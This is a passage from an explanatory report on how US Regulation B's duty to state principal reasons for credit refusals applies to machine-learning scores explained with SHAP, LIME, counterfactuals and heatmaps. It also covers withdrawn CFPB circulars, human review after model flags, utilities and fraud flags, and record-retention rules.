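The largest shortfall is in payment record in the first comparison and in card balances in the second, and the commentary allows both comparisons. Section 1002.9 doesn't require a lender to list its reasons in order, so a letter that names both factors complies under either comparison.

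If the lender uses the same group as its reference data, SHAP with independent removal gives exactly these shortfalls, as negative numbers. For a scorecard, or any other additive model without pair tables, ranking features by these SHAP values is therefore the same as using one of the two methods in the commentary.

This scheme is harder to apply to a model with interactions, because under the commentary each factor has its own score. In the made-up loan model, being close to their card limits adds 1.2 to the log-odds of default for most applicants but 1.8 for those who have also missed a payment, so card use has no single score to compare with an average.

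The commentary also accepts any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of the two it describes. A lender could argue that SHAP qualifies as a natural extension of those methods because it agrees with them on a scorecard and uses the same comparison groups. This seems reasonable, but the lender can't prove that the results are similar when neither original method works on its model. Splitting an interaction equally, as Shapley values do, is also only one possible way to extend the two methods. Neither § 1002.9 nor its commentary mentions SHAP or any other post-hoc explanation, so the text doesn't settle whether SHAP qualifies.

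LIME is further from the commentary because its weights don't measure a distance from any group's average. A lender would have to show that LIME still gives similar reasons, because the two methods often rank inputs differently.

The choice of comparison group also affects SHAP's results when a model has interactions. Suppose the lender has 100 applicants on file. Sixty have none of the loan model's four features, and 25 have only a missed payment. Ten narrowly passed. Of these, four have only high card use, four have high card use and a short history, and two have a missed payment and a short history. The last five have all four, like the refused applicant.

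| Input | Compared with all 100 | Compared with the ten who just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Card limits nearly used up | +1.39 | +0.36 |
| Missed payment in past year | +0.84 | +1.20 |
| Credit history under two years | +0.27 | +0.12 |
| Same job for five years | −0.38 | −0.40 |

A letter with three reasons would be the same in both cases. When a model has hundreds of inputs and the letter has room for four reasons, the choice of group could determine which ones the applicant reads.

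A factor can also drop out entirely, as card use did in an earlier comparison. If all ten of the people who barely passed had high card use, the letter would leave it out, even though lower card use alone would have got this applicant the loan. The commentary says a lender may not omit a principal reason, but it doesn't say what to do when an accepted comparison causes the omission. A careful lender could calculate the shares against both groups and name every factor with a large share in either.

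### Factors that a letter may not name

Reasons drawn from a scoring system must relate only to factors that the system scored. When SHAP removes inputs conditionally, it can attribute part of a score to a factor that the model ignored, and a letter citing that factor would break this rule. Lenders should therefore use independent removal for letters, even if they use another method for other checks.

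Conditional removal can still help a lender check whether an input such as postcode stands in for ethnicity, but one legal motive for that check has weakened. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) states that the act does not authorise *disparate-impact* claims, which challenge neutral-looking policies for their unequal effects. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the effective date as 21 July 2026 and notes that lenders still may not use neutral criteria as deliberate proxies. It adds that state laws and the Fair Housing Act may still allow claims based on effects. The other amendments concern special credit programmes and discouraging people from applying. The wording of the requirement for specific, principal reasons is unchanged.

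A blank field on the application form causes a different problem. Suppose the model adds 0.8 to the log-odds of default when an applicant leaves "years in current job" empty, and SHAP correctly ranks the blank first. Under the commentary, a lender that had enough data to decide can't give missing information as the reason, but it also can't leave out a principal reason, so any letter based on that score is open to challenge. The lender can avoid this by asking for the missing answer before scoring the application, or by building a model in which a blank never counts against the applicant.

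An important input may be a credit score that another company calculated. "Credit score" is an accurate name for the factor, but neither § 1002.9 nor its commentary expressly covers whether it is specific enough. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that used such a score must disclose up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of credit enquiries. Under the § 1002.9 commentary, this list does not replace the reasons for the refusal. A lender whose top-ranked SHAP factor is such a score would be safer naming the facts behind the refusal, such as overdue debts, if it can establish them.

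### Counterfactuals and heatmaps in a refusal letter

An applicant learns more from a counterfactual than from a factor's name, but a counterfactual may leave out a reason. Lower card use alone would have put the loan applicant's chance of default at 10 percent, and the absence of the missed payment alone would have put it at 13 percent, both below the lender's 20 percent limit. Removing only the short history would have left it at 33 percent.

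A lender that wrote only "we would have approved you with lower card balances" would omit the missed payment, which is almost as good a candidate for a principal reason. Giving both counterfactuals would probably satisfy the rule if the lender presented them as reasons for the refusal. The rule doesn't require counterfactual advice, and lenders may hesitate to give it because, as Günther and colleagues showed, it can become false when the applicant's other circumstances change. A lender could reasonably name the principal factors to comply with the rule and add a counterfactual, with its limits, to help the applicant.

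A heatmap on its own would almost certainly fail to meet a legal duty to explain. Suppose a lender used a neural network to examine scanned payslips, and Grad-CAM highlighted the upper right corner of one. The applicant would know which area influenced the result, but not whether the factor was the employer's name, the date or a crease in the paper. Someone at the lender would have to identify the factor and put it into words. The lender could not be confident that those words were accurate, because the map would be too coarse to separate the date from the employer's name.

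### The withdrawn circulars

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB told lenders that the duty to give reasons applies whatever technology they use. They could not use a complex algorithm if it prevented them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and not understanding their own model was no defence. The closest the CFPB came to a rule on attributions was a footnote saying that post-hoc explanations only approximate models. Lenders therefore had to be able to validate the accuracy of these approximations, which might be impossible for less interpretable models.

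This description suits LIME better than TreeSHAP, because TreeSHAP doesn't rely on an imitation of the model. A lender using TreeSHAP would still have to show that its baseline and its method of removing features identify the principal reasons. The footnote gives no criteria for validation, but an obvious first step would be to change each named factor and rerun the model.

Under a second circular, 2023-03, a lender could not tick the nearest reason on the sample form if that reason was inaccurate (CFPB, 2024). If an algorithm refused someone because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be acceptable. If a lender cut a customer's limit because of where she shopped, "purchasing history" would be too vague, and the lender would probably have to give details such as the type of shop.

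Both examples concern the step after SHAP, in which staff match inputs to a list of reason codes. A correct ranking can still lead to an unlawful letter if the code is wrong or too broad. Grouping related inputs makes an overly broad code more likely, because the natural name for a group of 30 spending columns is something like "purchasing history". However, the group's share is easier to calculate and more stable than separate shares for each column.

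The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with many other guidance documents. In its notice (Federal Register, 2025), it said that it would issue guidance only where necessary and where doing so reduced the burden on firms. It also said that it was cutting back enforcement, and that firms did not rely on the guidance enough to justify keeping it. It would not enforce or rely on the withdrawn documents during its review, but described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

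The withdrawal removed the CFPB's statement that lenders must validate post-hoc explanations. It didn't change Regulation B, which still requires accurate reasons, and it is hard to see how a lender could know its reasons were accurate without some form of validation. A court or another regulator could conclude from the regulation alone that validation is required, though it would not have to. The notice points out that the CFPB shares its powers with state authorities and other federal agencies, so a lender that sends an inaccurate letter could still face enforcement by them if the CFPB does less. SR 26-2, the bank supervisors' guidance, doesn't replace the withdrawn statement, since it describes no test for attributions.

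### When a person decides after the flag

Many flags only send a case to a person, and the commentary ties the reasons for a refusal to the stage that produced it. If the model rejects an application outright, the reasons come from the factors it scored. If the application passes the model but a loan officer rejects it after reading the file, the reasons come from the factors the officer reviewed. If the score falls between approval and refusal and the officer then rejects the application, the letter must draw on both sets of factors, preferably with no more than four reasons in total.

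A SHAP ranking covers only the model's part in the decision. Suppose the model puts an applicant in the middle band, mainly because of her card balances, and the officer refuses her because her payslips don't match her stated income. If the lender prints the top SHAP factors automatically, the letter leaves out the income mismatch that led to the refusal. The officer therefore has to record the reasons for refusing, and the lender has to combine them with the model's factors.

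Some lenders also reject applicants automatically for a single fact, such as a bankruptcy, and the rejection letter must name that fact. If the rule operates outside the model, SHAP values won't show it.

### Which flags the rules reach

Regulation B covers credit, meaning the right to defer payment. Most flags that banks and energy companies raise do not involve an application for credit.

| Decision in the United States | Does Regulation B require reasons? |
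|---|---|
| A lender refuses a loan because of a default or fraud score | Yes |
| A bank closes one customer's credit card after a fraud flag | Yes, unless it acts because of inactivity, default or delinquency |
| A bank declines a single card purchase | Generally no |
| A bank holds a transfer of the customer's own money | No |
| A regulated utility refuses to supply a new customer on credit | Yes |
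| A utility sends a technician to a flagged meter | No |
| A regulated utility closes an account over suspected theft | Unclear |
| A utility repairs or disconnects equipment after a flag | No |

The definition of adverse action has several exceptions, but none for suspected fraud. A lender whose fraud model rejects a loan application must therefore name the principal factors in the decision, even though this may help a fraudster with the next attempt. The lender has some protection because it doesn't have to explain how a factor counted. It could name the device used to apply, for example, without saying what was wrong with it.

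A bank would usually not have to give reasons for declining one suspicious card purchase. An online retailer like the one described earlier would not count as a creditor if it only accepted the card. The experiments with fraud analysts therefore tested explanations that this regulation wouldn't have required. It also wouldn't have required an explanation for the Sunday transfer if that had taken place in America, because the customer was moving her own money.

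An energy company's duties under Regulation B depend largely on how it bills. A utility must give reasons, but is exempt from the record-keeping rule for applications and accounts, if it supplies its service through pipes or wires and its charges, including those for late payment, are filed with or regulated by a public authority. An energy seller outside this category may have no duty to give reasons if it doesn't take payment through its own credit card accounts, adds no finance charge and doesn't agree to more than four instalments. Two households could therefore lose their accounts for the same reason, with only the regulated utility's customer entitled to an explanation.

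Sending a technician is not an adverse action, because it doesn't change the customer's credit. If the utility then closes her account, she could argue that it has terminated an extension of credit and owes her reasons. The utility could reply that she had not paid for the energy she used, and that actions connected with default are exempt. The regulation doesn't mention energy theft, so either reading is possible.

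If the customer is entitled to reasons and the technician found a bypassed meter, "fall in consumption" would be a poor reason to give her. The principal reason would be the bypassed meter, and a SHAP ranking would explain only why the company visited. If the technician found nothing and the company closed the account on the score alone, the ranking would matter much more, including any share it attributed to past losses in the building.

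Regulation B doesn't apply to a flagged transformer, a cracked solar cell or a forecast of high demand, because no one is applying for credit. Any duty to explain or record those decisions must come from energy regulation, safety law, contracts or the company's own policies. A heatmap that would be useless in a credit refusal letter might be adequate in a maintenance file, where an engineer can compare it with the equipment.

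### What the lender must keep

A lender must generally keep a consumer credit application and its records for 25 months after notifying the applicant of its decision, or 12 months for most business credit. The records include any written or recorded information the lender used to evaluate the application, the notice it sent, the statement of reasons and any written complaint from the applicant alleging a violation. If the lender learns it is under investigation or faces a lawsuit under the act, it must keep them until the matter ends.

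The model's inputs and score clearly fall within this duty, but the SHAP values may not. If the lender calculates them after refusing the loan, solely to write the letter, it can argue that it didn't use them to evaluate the application and so needn't keep them. If a loan officer saw them before deciding, they were probably part of the evaluation, which would make them a required record.

The record-keeping rule is worded more broadly for existing accounts. When a lender closes an account or worsens its terms, it must keep any recorded information "concerning the adverse action", which seems to include SHAP values it used to choose the stated reasons.

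The record-keeping rule doesn't explicitly require lenders to keep model versions, baselines, random seeds or explanation settings. "Information used in evaluating the application" could be read to include the model itself, but on a narrow reading, a lender could comply by keeping the application, the score and the letter. An auditor who opened that file two years later, within the 25-month retention period, couldn't recalculate the shares or check whether another accepted comparison group would have produced different reasons.

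This gap is more serious when the lender gives reasons only on request. An applicant can ask up to 60 days after the notice, and the lender then has 30 days to reply, so it may write its explanation almost three months after the decision. If the lender has retrained the model by then, it will need either an attribution stored at the time of the refusal or the old model with its inputs and reference data.
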